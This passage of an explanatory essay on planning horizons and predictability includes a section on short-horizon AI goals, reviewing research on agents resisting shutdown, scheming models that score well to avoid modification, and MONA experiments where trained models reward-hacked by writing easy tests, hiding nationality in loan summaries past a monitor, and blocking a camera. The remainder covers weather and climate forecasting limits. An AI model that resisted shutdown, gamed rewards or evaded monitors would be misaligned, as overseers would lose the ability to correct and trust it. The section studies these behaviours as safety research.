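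If the town could undo a mistaken reservoir at a total loss of only 5, building now would be worth 47.5 and waiting would be a mistake. Waiting would also be a mistake if the town expected to learn nothing in the five years, since building after the wait would have an expected value of 5. Millner and Heyen cite Arrow and Fisher's 1974 analysis of irreversible choices as an example of a two-period model in which the planner learns something before the second period. The town needs to know that the flooding is permanent and that it will soon know more about demand, but it doesn't need a forecast of demand in fifty years. Delay can be irreversible too, for example if a species in the valley dies out while officials collect evidence on how to protect it.

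The general argument for short plans fails for irreversible choices because the agent can't correct a mistake when it replans. Suppose an agent must commit to one of two activities. The first gives a reward of 2 per step for ten steps and then nothing, while the second gives 1 per step forever. With a planning γ of 0.9, the first is worth 13 and the second 10, so the agent chooses the first. With the true γ of 0.99, the first is worth 19 and the second 100.

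If the agent can switch after ten steps, its choice was correct, because taking the first activity and then the second is worth 110. If it can't switch, it loses 81, and later observations and replanning are useless. The states that matter most to people who want to influence the far future, such as extinction and lock-in, also can't be reversed. A planner could still use short plans for most decisions and look further ahead only before steps that may be irreversible. This requires recognising those steps in time, which is sometimes much easier than predicting what will follow them.

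### The forecast hidden in the end-state value

The main objection to short plans is that V, the estimated value of the end state, is a long-range forecast. With a γ of 0.99 and the same reward at every step, a five-step simulation covers only 5% of the total value, and the other 95% comes from V. A government that makes five-year plans for a goal a century away depends even more heavily on its judgment of what a good position in year five is.

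Relying on the estimated end-state value, V, can be harmful when rollouts are short. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) studies agents that learn from a fixed set of records and can't try anything new. Short rollouts often end in states whose values the agent has never had a chance to learn, and its estimates for them can be far too high. Longer rollouts reduce the weight on V, which is γ^H for a rollout of H steps. The paper's method therefore extends each rollout until the model's uncertainty becomes too large. The best length depends on whether the model or the end-state value is less reliable.

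Estimating V well enough to make a choice is still easier than forecasting the future. Overestimating V by 50 for every end state doesn't change the choice, since only differences between the options matter. An agent can also learn V from experience if it repeats similar tasks, as a chess program can by playing millions of games to the end. Nobody can do this for goals a century away, so a strategist has to use a proxy, something measurable at the end of a short plan that correlates with later success. Medical researchers do the same when they use surrogate outcomes such as blood pressure.

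A proxy does not have to be very accurate to be useful. If the proxy and the eventual value both follow normal curves and have a correlation of 0.3, a planner who always picks the option with the best proxy gets on average 30% of the improvement that perfect foresight would allow. But the correlation has to hold for the options the planner is comparing and continue to hold when the planner tries to raise the proxy. A correlation found in past data can fail to meet either condition.

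Money is a reasonable proxy when what the planner wants will still be for sale, its price will not have risen faster than the investment, and the planner or a trusted successor will control the funds. It would suit a foundation that expects to pay for disaster relief in fifty years, but not one that wants to save a species likely to die out in ten.

Knowledge is useful for many goals, so a planner can acquire it before deciding what to do with it. It is also hard to lose once many people have it. But others may use it to cause harm, which matters a great deal in research on dangerous viruses.

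A safety margin, such as food reserves or distance from a dangerous threshold, is the best of these proxies when the distant goal requires avoiding disaster in the meantime. No detailed forecast is needed to see that the margin serves that goal, but it gives little guidance once it is large.

All of these proxies can miss a change that affects the distant goal in some other way. Suppose a government adopts a constitution that speeds up economic growth and scientific research but makes its rulers impossible to remove. After five years the country may have more money, more knowledge and larger food reserves than it would have otherwise. A planner who scored the constitution on those three measures would approve of it, and could not correct the mistake later.

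## The case for giving AI agents short-horizon goals

Some AI safety researchers propose giving AI agents goals in which nothing after a near date counts. This is different from limiting how far ahead an agent plans, because an agent that plans only a few steps ahead can still have a goal a century away. The researchers argue that an agent with nothing to gain after Friday has little reason to collect resources for next year, or to stop people from switching it off on Saturday. They do not claim that later outcomes are unimportant or impossible to foresee.

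### Why distant goals favor staying switched on

Most goals are easier to achieve with more money, computing power and time. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) formalizes this observation. It defines a state's power as the reward per step that an agent could obtain from there on, averaged over many possible reward functions. Suppose the reward for being in each state is a random number between 0 and 1. A state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average reward. A state that offers a choice of two permanent destinations has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two such numbers. With nine destinations, the power is 0.9.

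Now suppose an agent can either accept shutdown, which leaves it in an "off" state forever, or avoid shutdown, spend one step in a waiting state and then settle in the best of nine others. The reward for the off state is random too, so some goals favor it. The chance that avoiding shutdown is the better choice works out as

(1 − γ)/2 + 0.9γ

The last column of the table is for a simpler agent, which earns a reward of 1 per step while running and nothing once it is off. It would give up as much as γ/(1 − γ) in reward now to prevent a shutdown at the next step.

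| Discount factor γ | Chance that avoiding shutdown is better | Most the simpler agent would give up |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 70% | 1 |
| 0.9 | 86% | 9 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 99 |

The theorems of Turner and colleagues cover much more general environments. At γ = 0 the best policy is to take the largest next reward, and *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proves that the same holds when γ is close enough to 0. Keeping options open tends to be optimal at every γ, but only in environments that meet strict symmetry conditions. The shutdown result applies more widely but assumes γ = 1, where the agent maximises its average reward over an unlimited future. For most reward functions, such an agent avoids permanent shutdown. Turner and colleagues conjecture that agents with γ near 1 would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

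"Most" here counts all the ways of assigning the same rewards to different states. Designers do not choose rewards at random, and *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) rightly objects that a fact about most reassignments tells us little about how a particular agent will behave. It also correctly points out that showing an agent would avoid shutdown falls far short of showing it would pursue a goal to the point of catastrophe. The theorems also concern perfectly optimal agents, which no trained system is. The theorems give a reason to expect more resistance to shutdown from agents with longer horizons, but no estimate of how likely that resistance is.

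### Patience and the shutdown button

Resisting shutdown uses up time and computing power, so one might hope that agents would rather get on with their work. Thornley (2024), in *The Shutdown Problem*, proves that this hope conflicts with usefulness. His example is an agent whose goal is to discover facts:

1. To be of much use, the agent should prefer discovering 101 facts at the second step to discovering 50 at the first.
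2. If people are about to shut it down anyway, the agent does not mind whether they do so now or after one more step in which it discovers nothing.
3. It therefore prefers discovering no facts now and 101 at the second step to discovering 50 now and shutting down before the second step.

The agent will give up 50 facts, and everything it would have used to find them, to keep its shutdown button unpressed for one more step. With ordinary discounting, it will make this trade at any discount factor γ above 0.495. The general theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are consistent and that it can rank any two outcomes. Under these assumptions, some agents prefer to be off and will sacrifice something to cause a shutdown. More patient agents will sacrifice more, whether to prevent a shutdown or to cause one.

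Thornley considers training impatient agents, with higher rewards for facts discovered sooner, and finds the approach promising. But impatience that makes an agent easier to shut down also tends to make it less useful. An agent with no patience at all would optimise only for its next step, which might last a fraction of a second, and would seem to us to be flailing wildly. For a more patient agent, people must make interfering with the shutdown button more trouble than it is worth to the agent. That may be feasible if the agent cares only about the next minute and has no access to the button, but it gets harder as the horizon grows.

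Thornley is also exploring a different solution, in which the agent cannot rank some outcomes against each other. Such an agent might have no preference between a short run and a long one, but still prefer more facts to fewer between runs of the same length. If this worked, the agent could be both patient and willing to shut down.

### An agent whose goal ends when the door opens

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, combine a short-term goal with a physical barrier:

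1. The agent's computer stands in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1.
2. The agent chooses its text to maximise the total reward for the current episode, and counts nothing after that.
3. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and any steps that remain earn a reward of 0.
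4. Only then can the operator leave the room and act on what the agent wrote.

All the rewards the agent was maximising are fixed by the time its text can affect the outside world, so it gains nothing by seeking power outside the room, although it might still try to influence the operator. Cohen and colleagues intend this argument to hold even for an agent that knows everything, so it does not depend on the agent forecasting badly.

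But an agent that is still learning might wrongly believe that its reward is whatever number the computer has stored, and that it could trick the operator into having someone change that number later. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, this belief fits the agent's experience as well as the truth does. Cohen and colleagues therefore penalise any model of the world that needs a lot of memory to predict what happens during an episode. A model that tracks the outside world as well as the room should need more memory than one that treats the outside as frozen until the episode ends. They prove that if this assumption is right and the penalty is strong enough, the agent will probably come to rely only on harmless models. They also prove that the agent will eventually earn at least as much reward as a human mentor, whom it consults less and less often.

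Neither proof covers the early episodes, and nobody could run the algorithm, because it would have to simulate the entire world along with many alternatives. The agent also earns its reward by convincing the operator, whether or not it is right. Cohen and colleagues do not consider this dangerous, since operators can discover a mistake and try again. That seems too optimistic when mistakes take years to appear. For example, an operator could leave the room with a persuasive plan for a drug that causes cancer a decade later.

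### Short-sighted training with a far-sighted overseer

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, offer a design that works with existing language models. They want to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would reject if they understood it. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each action with the rewards that follow it, so an agent can learn to set up a trick in one step and profit from it several steps later. MONA, which stands for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval", trains each action to maximise only

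reward for this step + overseer's approval

The overseer's approval is a prediction of how useful the action will be later, made without seeing its results. In receding-horizon control terms, the agent plans one step ahead and the overseer supplies V, the value of everything after that step.

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings, giving both methods the same rewards. In the first, Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned rewards for correct tests, even if they were not thorough. With ordinary training, the model learned to write very easy tests followed by bad code. Its measured reward was high, but the code did badly on better tests the researchers had held back. With MONA, the measured reward was lower and the code was better. The researchers had told the model to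 act as a bad programmer so that training had something to improve. The result therefore shows that this behavior can arise, but not how often it would in normal use.

In the second setting, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the rewritten text alone. The researchers had invented the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summary, describing the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and critically for an English one. The monitor almost never flagged this. When the researchers changed only the nationality, the accuracy of the model's decisions dropped sharply. The model trained with MONA was unaffected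 by the change, and its decisions were about as good as they could be without using nationality.

The third setting was a simple grid in which an agent had to push a box into a hole. The task ended when a camera detected a box going in, but an agent that blocked the camera's view could push in a second box and collect the reward twice. The one-step agent did not do this, and agents became more likely to do it as their horizon grew. When the researchers made the approval very noisy, the one-step agent became less reliable at the task itself. A somewhat longer horizon restored good performance without the agent blocking the camera.

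MONA stops working if the approval depends on real results. In the loan setting, Farquhar and colleagues tried basing approval on the decision that a fixed copy of the model made after reading the summary. The hidden signals came back, because they improved that decision. The approval has to be based on the results the overseer expects, so the agent learns only strategies whose value the overseer can see in advance. They give the example of a move by AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The move turned out to be brilliant, but MONA would probably never have taught it because it looked like a blunder to top players.

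MONA also can't prevent tricks that take a single step, such as writing code that contains the expected answers, and the agent still has a reason to mislead the overseer about the current step. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for today's systems, whose mistakes people can usually still detect and correct. The experiments with language models had only two steps, so they are weak evidence about tasks with thousands of steps.

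### Whether a short training horizon produces a short-term goal

A cut-off in training limits which outcomes can change the model, but the trained model may still pursue goals that extend past the cut-off. Suppose a developer trains a model on coding tasks that each last a day. One model might learn to pursue a good mark today, and another to pursue the software's success over years. If good work today serves both goals, the two models behave identically and earn the same rewards, so training cannot favor the first. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes this as the difference between myopic training and myopic cognition.

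In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith distinguishes two ways a model could acquire a goal that extends beyond its training episodes. The goal might arise because nothing in training selects against it. Or training might favor it, because a model with such a goal has a reason to score well now so that its developers keep the model as it is. In the second case, the model would look short-sighted throughout training. Carlsmith also thinks long training episodes make such goals more likely.

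The boxed agent avoids the problem only because its algorithm explicitly calculates which text will maximise the episode's reward, and nobody writes such a calculation into a language model. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA removes an incentive for multi-step tricks but doesn't guarantee that the model won't attempt them.

Training might also teach a model to pursue its grader's approval instead of the goal its designers intended. The two are hard to tell apart because they lead to the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards what the designers want. Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes a way to change what a model believes its grader rewards, so that pleasing the grader conflicts with the intended goal. A model that wants only reward in the current episode would fit the short-horizon proposal fairly well. But a model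 that also wants reward in future episodes could choose what the grader rewards too, so that choice would not show how far ahead a model's goal extends.

Direct tests of how language models treat time give confusing results. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, found that models discounted delayed payments three to eight times less steeply than people do. At the typical human rate, $100 in 100 days is worth about $43 now, but its value to the models was at least $67. In another test, they offered 30 models a choice between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years, with a deadline that only the first payment could meet. About half the time, the small model they studied most closely chose the payment that would arrive too late. Only leading commercial models, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Claude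 family, chose correctly at least 95% of the time, and the smaller Claude models did so using a simple rule that failed at longer horizons.

*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found even less consistency, with most models' choices following no normal pattern of discounting. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) quotes one model's explanation that it had no time preference of its own and had estimated a typical human one. That explanation may not be accurate, but imitation would account for much of the inconsistency. *EconEvals* (2025) asks models to choose on behalf of a user, so it measures the advice they give, which may differ from what they would pursue themselves. None of these tests shows how far ahead a model's goals extend when it is working as an agent.

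Rios-Sialer and colleagues also changed a model's time preference by adding a signal to its internal activity. This raised the odds that it would choose a long-term answer over a short-term one by a factor of about 3.4, but a stronger signal made its writing worse. Developers might one day use such methods to check or limit an agent's horizon, though so far the evidence comes from one small model answering questions.

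### A proposal to restrict long-term planners

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, published in *Science*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue that any sufficiently capable agent that plans over the long term has an incentive to deceive people and resist their control, and that tests are unlikely to reveal this. Because developers can't rely on tests to show that such agents are safe, the researchers conclude that governments should forbid developers to build them and strictly control the resources needed to do so. The group, which includes the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, also calls for mandatory reporting.

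A ban needs a definition of "long-term" that inspectors can apply. They can observe how long an agent works and how it was trained, but not how far ahead its goals extend. *Position* (2025), a later paper on regulating AI agents, proposes basing the rules on the sequences of actions that agents carry out by themselves. These sequences are easier to check than goals, though an agent could pursue a distant goal through many short sequences.

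Meanwhile, developers are training models for longer tasks. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), the length of software tasks that AI systems complete about half the time, measured by how long skilled humans take to do them, grew from seconds in 2019 to about sixteen hours by May 2026. *Occamy-1.0* (2026) describes a model for office work whose training gives each episode a single reward at the end, however many stages the work involved. This is almost the reverse of MONA, because the final outcome determines the credit for every step. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model trained for long-running tasks failed in ways that earlier tests had not caught. The company paused internal access, then restored limited access with more monitoring.

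These developments show that a voluntary limit on training horizons would go against commercial practice. But completing long tasks does not prove that the models have distant goals. The sixteen hours refer to the time a person would need, and an AI system may finish much sooner. An agent can also complete a long task one approved step at a time.

### What a short horizon costs

Companies have a commercial reason to give agents longer horizons. Suppose an agent can earn 1 unit a day, or spend 30 days improving a product and then earn 3 units a day. Over a year, the first plan earns 365 units and the second earns 1,005. An agent that counts only the next 30 days will always choose the first, and its owner may lose to a competitor whose agent looks further ahead. The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that greater intelligence adds little to long-range strategy, in which case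 people would lose little by doing the long-range planning themselves.

Under MONA, an overseer could approve the 30 days of improvement. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, warns that a naive version of short-sighted training could produce agents incapable of long-term planning. It describes approval as a possible remedy but calls for more experiments on how much performance would be lost.

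A short horizon can also cause harm directly. An agent with a γ of 0.99 per day gives an outcome in three years a weight of about 1 in 60,000, so it would accept nearly 60,000 units of damage then for one unit of benefit today. A factory run by such an agent might store its waste in cheap tanks that last two years, without the agent intending any harm. If somebody knows that the tanks will leak, an overseer can penalise their use. If nobody can foresee the leak, an agent with a longer horizon would not have prevented it either.

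### How much of the case depends on unpredictability

A distant goal can be unsafe even when the future is unpredictable. Shutdown is persistent, so its consequences for an agent are unusually easy to foresee. An agent that cannot predict the economy in ten years can still predict that it will achieve nothing then if it is off. Money and computing power are also useful to an agent that does not yet know what it will need them for, so it can make short plans to acquire them as proxies for a distant goal. An agent with a distant goal could therefore have good reasons to resist its operators even if it is worse at forecasting than they are.

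Poor foresight might weaken those reasons somewhat. If an agent can't tell whether resisting would work, it should lower its estimate of the benefit and may decide that resisting is not worth the effort. Designers should not rely on this, because the restraint would disappear as the agent's forecasts improved. The boxed agent is restrained instead by its goal, which ends with the episode, so better forecasts of the outside world give it no new reason to interfere there.

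Predictability affects how much performance an agent loses by having a short horizon. If prices can't be forecast more than a day ahead, an agent that trades shares loses little by caring only about today's profit. Jiang and colleagues found that planning with a lower γ can even improve results when data are scarce. A forestry agent would lose much more, because trees planted now will predictably be worth cutting in fifty years, and with a one-year goal it would never plant any unless an overseer rewarded it for doing so. A ten-year goal would hardly raise the trading agent's profits, but it would give the agent reasons to stay switched on for all ten years.

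## How fast weather and climate become unpredictable

Weather has the best-measured decay curve of any field, because forecasters can check their predictions against the outcome every day, all over the world. They usually score a forecast by the correlation between predicted and actual departures from the seasonal average, measured about five kilometres up. By convention, a forecast counts as useful while this correlation stays above 0.6. At that threshold, a forecast whose swings are as large as real weather's has a skill of only 0.2 relative to predicting the long-run average. Shrinking the forecast towards the average raises its skill to 0.36. Some predictability therefore remains when a forecast stops counting as useful.

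Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet (2015) report in *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction* that forecasts three to ten days ahead have improved by about one day per decade, so a six-day forecast in 2015 was as accurate as a five-day forecast in 2005. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz estimated in *Atmospheric predictability experiments with a large numerical model* (1982) that ten-day forecasts could become at least as good as the seven-day forecasts of the time. The European forecasting centre broke the "ten-day barrier" in February 2010, according to the WMO's *Weather and Climate Forecasting*.

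### Why better measurements buy less and less time

Researchers study how errors grow by simulating the atmosphere twice from almost the same starting state and comparing how the two runs diverge. In *Climatic Predictability*, Lorenz (1975) reports that small differences doubled every four days in the first crude models and every two to four days in larger ones. If errors double every three days, each halving of the initial error extends the forecast by three days, so a small enough initial error would in principle allow a forecast for any date.

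In *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion* (1969), Lorenz proposed that some fluids can be predicted only up to a fixed time, which reducing the initial error cannot extend, and argued that the atmosphere is one of them. Errors in small features, such as individual clouds, grow much faster than errors in large ones, and then spread to the larger features. In 1975 he estimated that small-scale errors reach their full size within a fraction of a day. After a day or so, they cause errors of about one degree in temperature and one metre per second in wind speed in the large-scale weather, even if forecasters measured it perfectly at the start. Those errors would then double every three days.

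The limit is finite because the times form a shrinking series. Suppose errors in features 500 km wide take four days to spoil the forecast of features twice as wide, and each step further down in size takes 60% as long as the step above it. An error that starts in infinitely small features then needs

4 + 2.4 + 1.44 + … = 4/(1 − 0.6) = 10 days

to reach the top. These figures are invented, but Jones, Wilczak and Georges, in *Dependence of forecast limits on the spatial resolution of the measurements*, did a similar calculation with Lorenz's own model. Observing features as small as 39 km instead of 78 km extended the forecast by only 1.4 hours. In that model, Lorenz could predict clouds about an hour ahead, ordinary weather systems a few days ahead and the largest patterns a few weeks ahead.

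Palmer, Döring and Seregin (2014) argue in *The real butterfly effect* that Lorenz used the term "butterfly effect" to mean this absolute barrier, not merely that small causes can have large effects. The barrier exists only if small features carry enough of the atmosphere's energy. It may also matter less in practice. Durran and Gingrich (2014) found that errors in simulations of two winter storms were largest at the longest wavelengths from the start, so errors in large-scale measurements may often be what limits a forecast.

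### The estimate of two weeks

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *What is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?*, tested how much forecasters could gain from better measurements. They ran the European centre's model, which divides the globe into cells about 9 km wide, from six starting dates in two seasons. For each date they made ten simulations with starting errors of a realistic size and ten with errors a tenth as large. The simulations differed from each other as much as randomly chosen weather states do after 10 to 12 days with realistic errors, and after 14 to 15 days with the smaller errors.

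The growth of the error closely followed the equation

dε/dt = (αε + β)(1 − ε)

where ε is the squared error as a share of its maximum, α is the growth rate of large-scale errors and β is a constant supply of new error from small features. Because of β, the error grows even from a perfect start. While ε is small, the time it takes to reach a level Δ is roughly

T ≈ (1/α) × ln[(Δ + β/α) ÷ (ε₀ + β/α)]

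where ε₀ is the initial error. If β is zero, this is the formula for ordinary chaos. The table uses invented values, with α at 0.5 a day and Δ at 0.5.

| Initial squared error (ε₀) | Days of forecast if β/α = 0 | Days of forecast if β/α = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7.8 | 7.6 |
| 0.0001 | 17.0 | 12.2 |
| 0.000001 | 26.2 | 12.4 |
| 0 | No limit | 12.4 |

Zhang and colleagues estimate that cutting today's initial errors by 20% would gain about one day of predictability, and halving them would gain about two. They found that a tenfold cut would gain three to five days, compared with almost seven if every halving gained two. Further cuts would add perhaps hours or minutes.

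This estimate's main weakness is that it compares simulations with each other, so it measures the predictability of the model, which may differ from that of the real atmosphere. A US model with 3 km cells gave similar results, but the team could run only one pair of ten-day simulations with it. Two other researchers, Žagar and Szunyogh, questioned the methods, and Zhang's co-authors replied in 2020. The two-week figure applies to single forecasts of the weather at a given moment. Averaging many forecasts with slightly different starting states cancels some of the errors, and work cited by Vonich and Hakim found that this method has skill up to about 23 days ahead.

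### What AI weather models have changed

AI weather models learn from about 40 years of reconstructed past weather to predict the atmosphere's next state, usually 6 to 24 hours ahead, and then use each prediction as the input for the next. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* that these models beat the best physics-based models on many common measures and need far less computing power. But they have not much changed how far ahead forecasts are useful. Pangu-Weather, a model from 2023, stays above the 0.6 threshold for 9.3 days, and a similar model that Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained themselves stays above it for 9.1 days. Zhang and colleagues gave about 10 days for the European physics-based model, but the tests differed, so a gap of this size is hard to interpret.

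AI models can also be run in reverse to find out which starting state would have given a better forecast. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, did this with the model GraphCast:

1. They started a two-day forecast from the reconstructed weather of a past date.
2. They compared it with the weather that followed.
3. They calculated how to change each number in the starting state to reduce the error, made a small change, and repeated this up to 100 times.
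4. They lengthened the forecast by three days at a time and repeated the process.

Vonich and Hakim applied this method to 732 starting times, two for every day of 2020, and tuned each forecast over 14 days. At day ten, the error was on average 86% lower than without tuning, and always at least 77% lower. For 61 of the dates, they extended the forecasts to 32 days, using more precise arithmetic. Those forecasts stayed above the 0.6 threshold for 27.5 days, and at day 15 they were about as accurate as the untuned forecasts at day 5. The changes to the starting state were on average no larger than typical errors in measuring the atmosphere. Vonich and Hakim also checked that the forecasts had not gained accuracy by becoming smoother.

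If these starting states were closer to the truth, they should improve other models too. They cut Pangu-Weather's error by at most 21%, on day four, compared with 62% for GraphCast on the same day. Much of the tuning had therefore compensated for GraphCast's own faults.

Vonich and Hakim have since cast more doubt on the result. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), they tuned the model instead of the starting state, separately for each of 36 dates. This cut the error over ten days by 76%, almost as much as the 79% from tuning the starting state. A correction with only 1,536 adjustable numbers, in a model with 36.7 million, still removed 71% of the error at day ten. So small a correction, refitted for every date, probably doesn't contain much new knowledge about the atmosphere. Vonich and Hakim now say they are less sure that their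 30-day forecasts are evidence of a longer limit, because they can't tell real improvement from overfitting.

The researchers then accepted changes to the starting state only if these also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast. The resulting states reduced forecast error by 31% in GraphCast and 21% in Pangu-Weather, compared with 79% and 14% without this restriction. This suggests that some of the original gain came from correcting real errors in the starting state. But the researchers used Pangu-Weather's forecasts both to select the changes and to score them, so the 21% partly reflects hindsight.

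### Missing butterflies

AI models may also be unable to reveal the atmosphere's limit because those tested do not reproduce the rapid growth of very small errors. Selz and Craig found this in Pangu-Weather in 2023 and later in AI models of quite different designs, and Hassanzadeh and colleagues confirmed it. In physics-based simulations, the smallest errors grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two, but in the AI models they grew at the same rate as larger ones. Each halving of the initial error therefore extended the useful forecast by the same amount of time, so these models have no two-week limit, whether or not the atmosphere has one.

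Hassanzadeh and colleagues trace the difference to training data that leave out small, fast features. They trained twelve networks of identical design on a simple artificial system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks trained on only the slow variables at long intervals forecast them well and showed no butterfly effect. Networks trained on all the variables at short intervals developed something like the butterfly effect, and their forecasts were about seven times worse. The four official versions of Pangu-Weather show the same pattern. The version that advances 24 hours at a time gives useful forecasts for 9.3 days. The version that advances an hour at a time gives useful forecasts for only 2 days, and its small errors grow faster. Some of that loss may come from errors compounding, since the hourly version takes 24 times as many steps.

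On this explanation, AI models forecast well because they learn the average influence of small features without simulating the features themselves. This helps with forecasting but makes the models less suitable for measuring predictability. Vonich and Hakim offered a different reading in 2025. Their tuned forecasts followed the real atmosphere for a month, which should be impossible if small-scale errors spoil every forecast within two weeks, so those errors may affect large-scale weather only weakly. But the tuning used the outcome, which weakens this argument. Each starting state contains millions of adjustable numbers, some of which could have encoded the effects of later disturbances that nobody could have known about in advance.

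A forecaster without hindsight would gain much less. When Vonich and Hakim added the average of all their corrections to every starting state, the error over 30 days fell by 1–2%. Most of each correction was specific to the weather of that moment, and its resemblance to later corrections faded within a day or two. The best-supported prospect is still that of Zhang and colleagues, who expect much better measurements and models to extend forecasts by three to five days. At the historical pace, those improvements would take 30 to 50 years.

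### Slower quantities stay predictable for longer

No single predictability limit applies to the whole atmosphere. Some of the ranges below are estimates of a limit, while others are how far ahead forecasters had managed to predict.

| What is forecast | How far ahead | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Winds in features under 200 km wide | Less than 3 days (limit) | Zhang and colleagues |
| Winds in features under 1,000 km wide | Less than 10 days (limit) | Zhang and colleagues |
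| Day-to-day weather in the middle latitudes | About 2 weeks (limit) | Zhang and colleagues |
| Large-scale weather patterns | About a month (limit) | Bauer and colleagues |
| Sea temperatures during El Niño | 3–4 months (achieved by 2015) | Bauer and colleagues |
| Global average warming | Several decades (achieved) | Hausfather and colleagues |

El Niño is a warming of the tropical Pacific that returns every few years and changes the weather in much of the world. Forecasters can predict it months ahead because the ocean warms and cools slowly. As Lorenz explained in 1975, a forecaster who knows the sea temperature can predict the average weather associated with it, even without being able to predict the weather on a particular day.

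Averaging over time makes this slow influence much easier to see. Suppose sea temperatures typically raise or lower a region's winter temperature by 1°C, while day-to-day weather varies by 5°C. A forecaster who knows the ocean's effect exactly has a skill of only 0.04 for a single day. If the winter contains the equivalent of 20 independent spells of weather, the same knowledge gives a skill of 0.44 for the winter average.

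Averaging does not remove the limit on predictability altogether. Lorenz suggested that annual averages might be predictable two years ahead but not ten, and ten-year averages twenty years ahead but not a hundred. He also gave the example of a very easy long-range forecast that the next ice age would not begin within a century.

### Predicting the effect of an outside cause

Forecasts of global warming do not depend on knowing the present weather. Lorenz distinguished between predictions that start from the present state and predictions of how the climate responds to an outside change, or forcing, such as a doubling of carbon dioxide. A small error in today's winds ruins a weather forecast for next month but barely affects a calculation of how much extra heat the planet will retain. The second type of prediction is close to a causal forecast because it concerns the difference that the carbon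 dioxide makes.

Some of these predictions are now old enough to check. Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001 with the temperatures observed up to 2017, or up to the year when the projection ended. Ten were consistent with the observed warming, four were too high and three were too low. The average skill was 0.69 against a baseline of no change. (They calculated it from the typical error in the warming trend, without squaring.)

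A projection can fail because the climate model is wrong or because people emit more or less than the modelers assumed. Hausfather and colleagues therefore also compared projected and observed warming per unit of forcing, and 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations on that measure. The table gives six examples.

| Projection | Years checked | Skill for warming over time | Skill for warming per unit of forcing |
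|---|---|---|---|
| Mitchell, 1970 | 1970–2000 | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| Rasool and Schneider, 1971 | 1971–2000 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| Nordhaus, 1977 | 1977–2017 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Hansen and colleagues, 1981, scenario 1 | 1981–2017 | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| Hansen and colleagues, 1988, scenario B | 1988–2017 | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| First report of the UN climate panel, 1990 | 1990–2017 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

The 1988 projection overestimated warming by about 54%, largely because it assumed too much growth in methane and other gases. Mitchell's projection had the opposite problem. Several models from the 1970s ignored the time the ocean takes to warm, which made their warming too fast, and every gas except carbon dioxide, which made it too slow. The two errors partly cancelled, so some of the early success was luck. A forecast of "no change" is also easy to beat on a warming planet. It was a fairer baseline in 1970, when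 people thought the world had been cooling for decades, than in 1990, when a forecaster could have extended the recent trend.

Even with these reservations, past climate projections have been useful 30 to 40 years ahead. A longer horizon can help because warming accumulates. If the planet warms by 0.02°C a year and natural fluctuations are typically 0.1°C, the warming equals a typical fluctuation after five years and is six times as large after thirty. Skill relative to a forecast of no change then rises with the horizon, as long as the forecast of the forcing remains accurate. That forecast depends on population, economic growth and technology, and most early projections overestimated future carbon dioxide.

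### What the weather implies for the dispute

A single action can have effects of both kinds. A power station that burns coal for a year changes which storms form in later decades, and nobody can say whether those changes will do more good or harm. Burning the coal also warms the planet slightly on average, and scientists can predict the direction and rough size of that effect. The first effect fits the claim that distant consequences wash out in expectation, but the second is a counterexample to any general version of it. A planner who discounted both effects at one rate, based on the record of weather forecasts, would ignore good information about the second.

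The success of these climate projections gives only limited support for far-future planning. They succeeded because physicists understood the mechanism, the cause kept acting in the same direction, and the quantity was an average over the whole planet. They predicted temperature, not how good or bad the results would be for people. We also cannot infer from chaos in the atmosphere how far ahead a very intelligent AI could plan, since its plans might depend mostly on quantities that change slowly.

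To find the limit for daily weather, researchers would need tests that don't rely on hindsight. The most convincing result would be a series of forecasts, issued before the event, that regularly stayed above the 0.6 threshold for more than 15 days. Without such forecasts, they could start physics-based models from Vonich and Hakim's tuned states, or check those states against measurements not used in the tuning. Vonich and Hakim propose tuning one starting state in two AI models at once, so that it can't simply compensate for either model's faults. Much more detailed simulations, started on many more dates, would show whether small-scale errors spread to large-scale weather as fast as Lorenz thought. If they do, even a perfect forecasting model would extend forecasts by only a few days.

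## How fast economies, populations and technologies become unpredictable

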